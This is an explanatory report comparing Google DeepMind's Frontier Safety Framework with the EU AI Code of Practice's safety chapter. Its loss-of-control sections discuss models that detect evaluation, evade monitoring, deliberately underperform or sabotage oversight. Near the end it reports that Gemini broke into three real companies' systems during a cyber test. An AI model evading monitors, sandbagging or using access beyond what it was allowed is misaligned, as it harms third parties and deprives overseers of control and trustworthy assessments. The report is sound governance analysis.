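# Google's Frontier Safety Framework and the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

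## What the EU Code requires and what Google signed

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025. Companies that make AI models can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Google signed the Code that summer and committed to keep a written safety framework and to report on each of its most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Google already had its own protocol for severe risks from its models, the Frontier Safety Framework, and has issued two new versions since signing.

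### The AI Act's duties and the standing of the Code

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, the large models, such as Google's Gemini, that many different products run on. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

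Article 55 of the Act places four further duties on providers of the most advanced models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it with adequate cybersecurity. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and has effects that can spread at scale.

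The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety rules thought this threshold would soon cover too many companies. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had drafted the rules for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They listed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models they had in mind, so Google is covered however narrowly the Commission defines the group.

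Article 55 does not specify what counts as an adequate evaluation or an acceptable risk. The Code fills in that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security ("the chapter"), is only for providers covered by Article 55.

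Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but those that don't must still meet their obligations and prove their compliance in some other way. In its *General FAQ* on the Code, the European Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It adds that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. With signatories, the Commission intends to focus on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

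Signing the Code does not give a company immunity. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office could accept that a company had followed the Code and still find a breach of Article 55. Because the Act is the binding law, a company that departs from the Code can also argue that it met its duties by different means. Unlike a harmonised standard, a stronger instrument in EU product law, the Code gives those who follow it no presumption of conformity, as lawmakers stated in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new text, and a company may withdraw its signature at any time.

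### The ten Commitments

Samwald and colleagues divide the chapter into ten Commitments, and each Commitment into Measures that say how to carry it out. A signatory undertakes to:

1. Adopt a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework that describes how the company manages systemic risk, then apply it, keep it current and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model through a structured process, and write scenarios of how each risk might come about.
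3. Analyse each of those risks. The company gathers outside information, tests the model, traces the paths to harm, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. After release it keeps monitoring the model and, as a rule, gives independent evaluators free access to it.
4. Decide by criteria set out in its framework whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and go ahead with development, release or use only if they are. Otherwise the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.
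5. Put in place safety mitigations that hold up under attack, for instance against jailbreaking (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The examples in the text include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages.
6. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access. The company must name the attackers it means to withstand. At a minimum these are insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.
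7. Write a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market, give it to the AI Office and keep it up to date.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, back it with staff, money and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that the company does not retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities.
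9. Track, document and report serious incidents, within deadlines that depend on the kind of harm.
10. Keep records for the AI Office to inspect, and publish summaries of the framework and the Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Much of what the chapter requires depends on two flexible terms. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", so matching competitors is not enough to satisfy a Measure that uses the term. "Appropriate", which appears throughout, means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This flexibility lets the chapter stay current as the technology changes, but it also leaves much open to dispute between a company and the AI Office, since few of the Measures contain a number for checking a company's work.

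On the choice of risks there is less room. Under Commitment 2 a company draws up its own list, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, but it must always include four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
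- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, where a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers.

For these four risks, the company must also define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. For any other systemic risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers don't suit it.

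### One framework, many Model Reports

Each company has a single EU-required framework, which sets out its general rules: when during development it will run quick tests, the risk tiers and the reasons for them, the safeguards each tier requires, and who is responsible for what. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. Once a model is on the market, the company must assess at least every twelve months whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate.

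A Model Report, by contrast, is about a specific model. It describes the model, its safeguards and their limits, and gives the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. Above all, the company has to justify in detail why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. One report may cover several models only if assessing one makes no sense without the others.

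Suppose a company's framework sets a tier at the point where a model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. In the Model Report, the company must show whether a particular model has reached that tier and how it knows. A reader with only the framework can judge whether the tier is set at a sensible point, but not whether the company has applied it properly.

Under the chapter, a company must give the AI Office its full framework but has to publish at most a summary, from which it may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. Google's Frontier Safety Framework could therefore be the same document as the framework Google must give the AI Office, or a separate one.

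### Google's signature and its reservations

On 30 July 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the decision in a blog post, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. Google signed every chapter, according to the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", and xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter (Euronews, 2025).

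Walker wrote that the final Code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had, but said Google was still concerned that the Act and the Code together could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He cited departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

He did not tie these complaints to particular Measures. Copyright has its own chapter and does not bear on safety frameworks. The other two complaints plausibly refer to requirements in the Safety and Security chapter, though this is an inference from the text and Google has not confirmed it. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it releases a model, which takes time. The Model Report must also include a high-level description of the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, which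 is information companies usually keep from their rivals. The AI Office is entitled to the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, but EU law binds the Office to confidentiality.

The reservations did not narrow Google's commitment, because it signed every chapter of the Code when it could have signed only part, as xAI did. Walker promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code "proportionate and responsive". He did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework or say whether Google would change it to fit the Code.

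### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, three days after Walker's post. For the first year the AI Office had no power to enforce them. It promised that if a signatory had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the European Commission would treat the company as acting in good faith and help it adhere to the Code.

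Enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 for new models, including those Google has released since August 2025. For models already on the market when the duties began, the European Commission set the date at 2 August 2027. Gemini 2.5 Pro is in this older group, since the chairs listed it among models on the EU market in July 2025.

The AI Office can now demand documents and answers from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to correct a fault or to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; for a company of Google's size, the percentage is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, noted that refusing an information request is enough by itself for a fine. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, described draft procedural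 rules that would set a five-year limit on fining. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a ceiling of ten years.

Staffing is the weaker side of enforcement. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the chairs had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

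Days before enforcement began, the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. It is best known for delaying rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market four more months to mark AI-made content. The lawmakers' stated reasons for delay concern only those rules. On 31 July the Commission confirmed that it would enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and it did so. Google's duties under Article 55 and the timetable for enforcing them did not change.

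Two of the changes affect Google's position. The European Union removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal implementing act, which could have given the Code general validity across the Union. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the obligations in the Act and publish the result, and companies may still rely on a code that passes. The Code is therefore still a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, as it was when Google signed, but following it does not guarantee compliance.

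The other change gives the AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. For Google, this includes the Gemini app and the AI features of Google Search. The office that receives Google's Model Reports will therefore also supervise many of the products through which people use those models. In that role, it can inspect premises and impose daily penalties if a company does not cooperate. These additional powers apply to the products and do not add to what Google must put in its safety framework.

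## How Google's framework compares with the one the Code requires

### How Google presents the document

Google's framework is older than the Code. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, issued the first version in May 2024 and the second in February 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is version 3.0, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1. Both came out after Google signed the Code, and neither names the Code or the AI Act. Version 3.1 comes closest to citing a law, in a footnote that links to Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

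Some of the wording is nevertheless close to the Code's. Under the chapter, a company must reassess its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". Version 3.0 has nearly the same trigger and the same two-part check of adequacy and adherence, and it describes the purpose as "the management of systemic risk". Under both versions, assessors should also consider whether safeguards might be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", three verbs that also appear in the chapter's rule on safety margins.

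In version 3.1, Google replaced "systemic risk" with "significant and severe risk". This may be only tidying, since the new version adds a separate class of significant harm. Google kept "high-impact capabilities", another term from the Act, and added a reference to models' "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", three terms used throughout the chapter. The overlap suggests that Google drafted with the Code in mind, but it has not said so.

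No public statement has surfaced in which Google identifies its Frontier Safety Framework as the one the Code requires. In the launch post for version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Flynn, King and Dragan said the update drew on lessons from earlier versions, outside experts and evolving best practice. They described misaligned models as ones that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them. This nearly matches the Code's definition of loss of control, but they did not mention the Code. Google later added a short note to the same post announcing version 3.1. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the framework central to the launch of Gemini 3 but doesn't mention the Code either. By contrast, OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code, as Daws reported in *OpenAI aligns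 safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published separate frameworks for complying with their legal duties. Google does not appear to have done the same, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version by a member of the research group GovAI. The Frontier Safety Framework is therefore the best public guide to how Google intends to meet Commitment 1.

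### Risks and capability levels

Google builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 3.1 it added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. Each of the chapter's four mandatory risks has a counterpart among these levels. Google has no domain called "loss of control", but its levels for misalignment and for machine learning research fall under that risk, because the chapter lists models that autonomously create or improve AI as one of its sources.

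| Risk in the chapter | Google's capability levels | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | CCL: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2 in version 3.0, 2+ in version 3.1 |
| | TCL, new in 3.1: helps the same actors cause significant but not severe harm | None stated |
| Cyber offence | CCL: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2, then 2+ |
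| Harmful manipulation | CCL, exploratory: can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm | 2, then 2+ |
| Loss of control | CCL: has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates | 3 in both |
| | CCL: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 in both |
| | TCL, new in 3.1: has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None stated |

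Some of Google's risk domains are narrower than the chapter's. Google treats the chemical and biological domain only as misuse by hostile actors, whereas the chapter also covers accidents. Version 3.1 describes Google's search for further risks in more detail than earlier versions did, but Google still arrives at the same domains and leaves other harms, such as threats to democratic processes, to its general AI policies.

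A bigger difficulty is that the chapter requires measurable tiers, and neither version defines "severe" or, in the case of the new TCLs, "significant". The two levels for chemical and biological weapons differ mainly in those words. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template based mainly on the chapter, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches the template's sample tier for cyber offence if it solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The biological tier refers to weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. METR warns that its template may not fully adhere to the Code and that the Code does not prescribe these particular definitions. Still, an outsider could test a model against METR's cyber tier but not against Google's.

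Google's tests may well contain such numbers. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to a CCL or TCL, and for each CCL it sets an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches the CCL itself. This partly serves as the safety margin that the chapter requires, because it allows for progress between assessments. The published text does not give the thresholds or say how far below the CCLs they are. Under version 3.1, Google may also move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, provided that it finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL. That is reasonable if a test proved too easy, but it means that crossing a threshold commits Google to little more than examining the model more closely.

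Google also has only one CCL for each kind of misuse, so once a model reaches it, the framework lacks the higher, unreached tier that the chapter requires. This could already matter for biological risk, because METR noted in August 2025 that Google, as a precaution, was treating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as a model that may have reached such a threshold. In its template, METR tells companies in that position to add a second tier, but the tier Google added in version 3.1 is lower than the existing one.

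The chapter unambiguously requires a company to forecast when it will pass its highest tier so far. Samwald and colleagues accept a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company may draw on estimates made jointly with competitors, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Google gives no estimate in either version of its framework.

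### When Google reassesses a model

The chapter requires a company to run light tests at trigger points that its framework must describe and justify. The company must also do a full assessment before release, and again if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds.

Google likewise assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. Under version 3.0 of the framework, an updated model needed another assessment if it had a meaningful new capability or a material gain in performance. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes that the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model acceptable. A model that has only become better at translation, for example, no longer needs the full set of tests. The new rule is closer to the chapter's standard, although it relies more on Google's judgement.

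The chapter lists more reasons to reassess a model than Google's framework does, including access to new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a change in the model's tendencies, serious incidents and better testing methods. Google says it repeats its capability assessment when a model becomes more capable, though it may revise its judgement of the risk based on what it learns from monitoring a released model.

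Version 3.1 names the end of a post-training run as a trigger point for testing. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Google does not explain why testing at that point is sufficient. METR's examples of trigger points include each doubling of effective computing power, and the times just before a company gives new teams access to a model or gives the model new tools.

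### The rule for accepting a risk

If a model has reached none of the levels, Google deems its risk acceptable. If it has reached one, Google asks whether the risk that remains after safeguards on its use is acceptable, and whether its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are secure enough. Version 3.0 introduced these conditions with "for example", which left Google free to accept a risk on other grounds. Google dropped those words in version 3.1, and the conditions now read as requirements.

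Google's requirements remain loose because the company lists factors to weigh without setting the level of risk it will accept. The Code's Safety and Security chapter also requires a company to judge the overall risk from a model, after judging each risk separately. Google has no rule for combining risks across its domains. METR points companies to published examples of such a rule, including one that caps the yearly probability of a model enabling someone to damage critical infrastructure.

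In assessing misuse, Google considers, among other factors, what other companies' models can do and how well they are protected. Suppose a rival has released a model that gives the same help with cyber-attacks and has weaker safeguards. An attacker can already use that model, so by Google's reasoning its own release adds little risk. Both versions contain this allowance. The argument is sound as an estimate of the additional harm from one release, but it is much less attractive as a rule for a whole industry, because each company could cite the others and the least careful would set the standard.

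It also fits poorly with the chapter. The chapter lets a company study rival models when it analyses a risk, and it relaxes several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. But the company must have good visibility into the reference model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A badly protected rival would fail that test. The chapter requires a company to determine whether the risks from its own model are acceptable, and another company's carelessness is at best indirect evidence of that.

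For a model that has reached a CCL, Google also prepares a safety case, which is a written, checkable argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The safety case was the main document for this purpose in version 3.0, but in version 3.1 it supplements a "residual risk assessment", which Google also carries out for models that have reached only a TCL. An internal body must approve the result before release. The chapter requires a detailed justification for every covered model, including those below Google's thresholds, though it does not use the term "safety case".

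Google's framework is also less complete than the chapter requires on two further points. The chapter requires a company's framework to describe whether, and by what process, outsiders such as governments influence the decision to go ahead. Google DeepMind writes only that it may engage them "where appropriate", although Google's progress report names several outside testers of Gemini 3, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The chapter also requires companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a released model if necessary, while Google commits only to not deploying unacceptable models and to updating its assessments and safeguards after deployment.

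### Security and internal use

Version 3.1 moved furthest towards the Code on security. Google uses security levels for model weights that were devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Version 3.0 recommended level 2 for all three kinds of misuse. The new level 2+ addresses the two kinds of attacker that the chapter requires companies to guard against at a minimum, insiders and capable non-state groups. Google's examples of the extra measures include background checks, reviews of training data for tampering, isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs, and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries. Most of these closely resemble measures in the chapter's security appendix.

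Google's framework is less binding than the Code. Google says that the extra measures "may include" its examples, whereas a signatory that departs from a measure listed in the Code's appendix must achieve the same objective by other means. Google's security levels are also recommendations, which apply once a model reaches a CCL, though Google adds that its actual security may often be higher. Google may accept less than the recommended level if its protection matches that of comparable models elsewhere, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The chapter's exemption from the security Commitment is narrower, covering only models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. METR's template is stricter than Google's framework and sets level 3 for both cyber and biological risk.

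A model can also do harm before its release, through the company's own use of it, so the chapter covers development and use as well as sale. In version 3.0, Google extended its safety-case reviews to "large scale" internal deployments of models that reach a CCL for AI research. Version 3.1 refers instead to "high-risk" internal deployments, such as using a model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. The newer test is better because even a small team can put a model to dangerous use. For misuse, however, Google now states that its deployment safeguards are not required internally, reasoning that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might abuse a model.

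### Loss of control as a worked example

The change between versions is clearest for models that might escape human control. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind set out two levels of "instrumental reasoning". At the first, a model could understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out that it would undermine human control. At the second, Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google called both levels illustrative and attached no acceptance rule or security level to them. Because the chapter requires both tiers and an acceptance rule for this risk, version 3.0 fell short as written. Its levels for AI research covered only part of the gap.

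Google turned the first level into the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL in version 3.1, with almost the same definition. If tests showed that a new model could tell when it was being evaluated and could evade simple monitoring, Google would periodically assess the misalignment risk, looking at the model's tendencies, its abilities and the defences against it. Google could accept the risk if safeguards had reduced it far enough, or if the model was "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The rule covers external release and high-risk internal use, but not further development. If Google found the risk from internal use too high, it would add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

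This rule fills a gap, but its second ground is weak. Google would have to infer a model's tendencies largely from its behaviour, and a model reaches this level because it can recognise its circumstances and get round basic oversight, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence. The chapter addresses this problem by requiring evaluation methods that minimise the risk of deception, including deliberate underperformance. Version 3.1 has no equivalent requirement.

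Google also classed this level as significant harm, below severe, so a model that reaches it does not need a safety case. It dropped the second of the old levels, which covered models whose reasoning it can no longer usefully monitor. The remaining higher levels are based on how far a model speeds up or automates AI research, which is a different ability from evading oversight. METR's template has separate tiers for AI research and sabotage, and defines the sabotage tier by outcomes such as disabling monitoring or corrupting a successor model. For a model that reaches the research tier, the template calls for a safety case approved by both a governance board and a third party.

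### Yearly review and governance

In version 3.0 Google promised to update the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promised only to review it that often. This matches the chapter, which requires a yearly assessment and an update only if appropriate. Google now lists what changed in each new version but mostly omits the reasons, which the chapter also requires. Google also doesn't mention two other things the assessment must contain: how it expects to develop and use its models over the next year, and a record of any breaches of the framework, with plans to prevent more.

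The two texts differ most on governance. Version 3.0 of Google's framework referred to an "appropriate governance function" without describing it. Version 3.1 has a three-sentence section on governance, in which Google DeepMind states that the company has a comprehensive governance structure, has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The phrase about responsibilities matches the wording of the Code's Safety and Security chapter except for its spelling.

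Measure 8.1 then divides that responsibility into four parts. In October 2026 the EU published a report on how to interpret the measure, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by DG CNECT, the European Commission department that includes the AI Office. The report identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification and gives companies a detailed checklist. It also confirms that a company must describe the allocation in its framework, not just have one internally. Google wrote version 3.1 six months before the report, but the requirement had been in the Code since July 2025.

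Google's progress report, published two months before version 3.1, names two bodies that could fill some of these roles. The table compares them with the arrangements that the chapter presumes to be sufficient.

| Responsibility | Arrangement in the chapter | Nearest body Google has named |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk | AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board |
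| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks from their models | Launch Review forum, which approves model releases |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or products supports and monitors the process | None |
| Assurance | An audit function tells the board or an independent body whether the process is adequate | None |

Even the first two matches are partial. The Council advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence, but Google does not describe it as supervising the framework. The forum approves releases, but Google does not identify the executives responsible for the risks. Neither body appears in version 3.1 of the framework, and a reader cannot tell from it who has the authority to block a deployment. Google could fill this gap more easily than most of the others, since naming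 the responsible roles would require no new research and reveal little to a competitor.

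## What Google reports to the EU AI Office and what it publishes

By signing the Code, Google committed to send the AI Office, in confidence, its EU-required framework, a Model Report for each covered model, and reports of serious incidents. The Code requires Google to publish much less.

### What the AI Office must receive, and when

Samwald and colleagues set the following deadlines in the chapter.

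| Document | Deadline | Permitted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, and each update | Five business days after the company approves it | None |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | Five business days after the company approves it | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | Only in exceptional circumstances |
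| Later incident reports | At least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, then a final report within 60 days of its resolution | None stated |

A company must approve its framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and no more than four weeks after it notifies the Commission that the model meets the Act's condition for systemic risk. It does not have to send the AI Office its yearly framework assessment, but it must keep records of its key decisions and provide them on request.

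A Model Report is a far larger undertaking. Besides the test results and the case for accepting the risk, it must contain:

- an account of how the company built the model, how it differs from the company's other models, and whether the company uses it to develop, oversee or test other models;
- the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything);
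- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities;
- an explanation of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification if no outside evaluator took part;
- a description of how future models may differ from current ones in their abilities and tendencies;
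- anything that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient architecture or a model whose written reasoning people find harder to follow.

The 15-day delay is available only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report must already give the reasons for going ahead and any changes to the wider risk landscape, so a company cannot release a model first and work out its justification later. But it can delay most of the supporting evidence, so a model could be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results.

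After release, the company must update the report whenever it has to repeat its full assessment. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, it must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change. For each of its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month.

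Google can also skip the six-monthly update for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model already on the market when the Code was published can serve as the reference without its own Model Report, if it meets the other conditions. Google could in principle use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reference for less capable models.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. The first report must cover the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing,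 and the Commission also said so when it published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### What the public need not see

Google makes the initial judgment about whether systemic risk makes it necessary to publish a summary. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. If a model is no riskier than a safe reference model, Google does not have to publish anything about it under this rule.

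The AI Office may therefore hold a fuller version of Google's framework than the 20 pages Google published in April 2026, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does. A fuller version could contain the alert thresholds, the forecast of when Google will pass its next risk tier, and the names of the executives responsible. If the Office holds only the same 20 pages, the missing forecast and the vague account of responsibilities are shortcomings in what Google gave its regulator as well as in what it showed the public.

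Google's framework commits Google to much less disclosure than the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires. Under version 3.1, if Google finds that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company would "aim to share" relevant information with the appropriate authorities where doing so would make frontier AI safer. The information may include the model's characteristics, evaluation results and plans for safeguards, subject to Google's concerns about confidentiality and proprietary information.

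These conditions exclude nearly every model Google would expect to release. The clause does not cover a model below the CCLs, even if it has reached a TCL, or a model that has reached a CCL but has safeguards Google considers adequate. Because Google also commits not to deploy a model whose risk it finds unacceptable, the clause would apply mainly to unreleased models and to released ones whose safeguards had failed. Under the chapter, by contrast, the AI Office receives a report on every covered model, including those the company considers safe, and can check that judgement.

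The clause does not free Google from its commitments under the Code. It reads as a general policy towards governments, and Google can send the AI Office far more than it promises there. But someone who read only Google's framework would not learn that the AI Office is entitled to a report on each of Google's most capable models.

### Google's public reports on its models

Google's model cards and Frontier Safety Framework reports are the nearest public equivalents of a Model Report. A model card briefly describes a model, its uses and its limits. A framework report covers how Google assessed a model against the framework's capability levels. The disclosure clause mentions neither document and sets no deadline for Google to publish them.

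In spring 2025, before the Code was final, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, after people had already started using the model. Under the Code, the AI Office must now have at least an interim report when a model goes on the market, but there is no deadline for the public summary.

A public summary can satisfy the Code and still omit most of what is in the Model Report. Outside readers perhaps lose the most when it leaves out the random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. A low score can mean that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that the testers failed to draw it out, and the samples help experts tell which. Unless the public report gives the alert thresholds, readers also cannot tell how close a model found to be below a CCL came to reaching it. Google can also keep private its detailed comparison of risks with and without safeguards, its account of who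 influenced the release decision, and its plans for developing the model further.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office can also request information that companies have not sent it. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler wrote that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

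Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the Commission's questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

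Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received the safety questions, but did not name them. She added that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them, which is weak evidence either way. Google is an obvious candidate for such a request, but it could also be one of the companies the Commission was already talking to.

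The questions overlap heavily with the Model Report, in which a signatory must already describe its security measures and the access it gives outside evaluators. If Google received the questions, it should already have written much of the answer.

### The Gemini test incident

In May 2026, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models, was running the test, and the model had internet access it was not supposed to have. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

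The damage appears to have been limited. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information from the systems. Sabin wrote that the model stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures.

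Irregular also ran the tests behind similar intrusions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It told the companies concerned in late July and later described the breaches as a single issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the shared cause as evidence less of four companies losing control of their models than of a failure to manage one supplier. That is a fair reading of the cause, but it does not determine who had to report what. Under the chapter, a company's duty to report depends on whether its model was directly or indirectly involved in a serious incident, and a contractor's mistake belongs in the root cause analysis.

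Google was the last of the four to make its incident public. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the intrusions did not require public disclosure. A headline in TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* gives the delay as "months", which fits if it is counted from the intrusions. Counted from Irregular's warning, the delay was about seven weeks.

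Google's position on public disclosure is defensible under the Code, because the chapter requires incident reports to authorities, not to the public. It remains unclear whether Google told the AI Office. In the statement Sabin quoted, Adkins mentioned the affected organisations and the testing partner but no regulator. Google may still have reported the incident, since a company can file a confidential report without announcing it.

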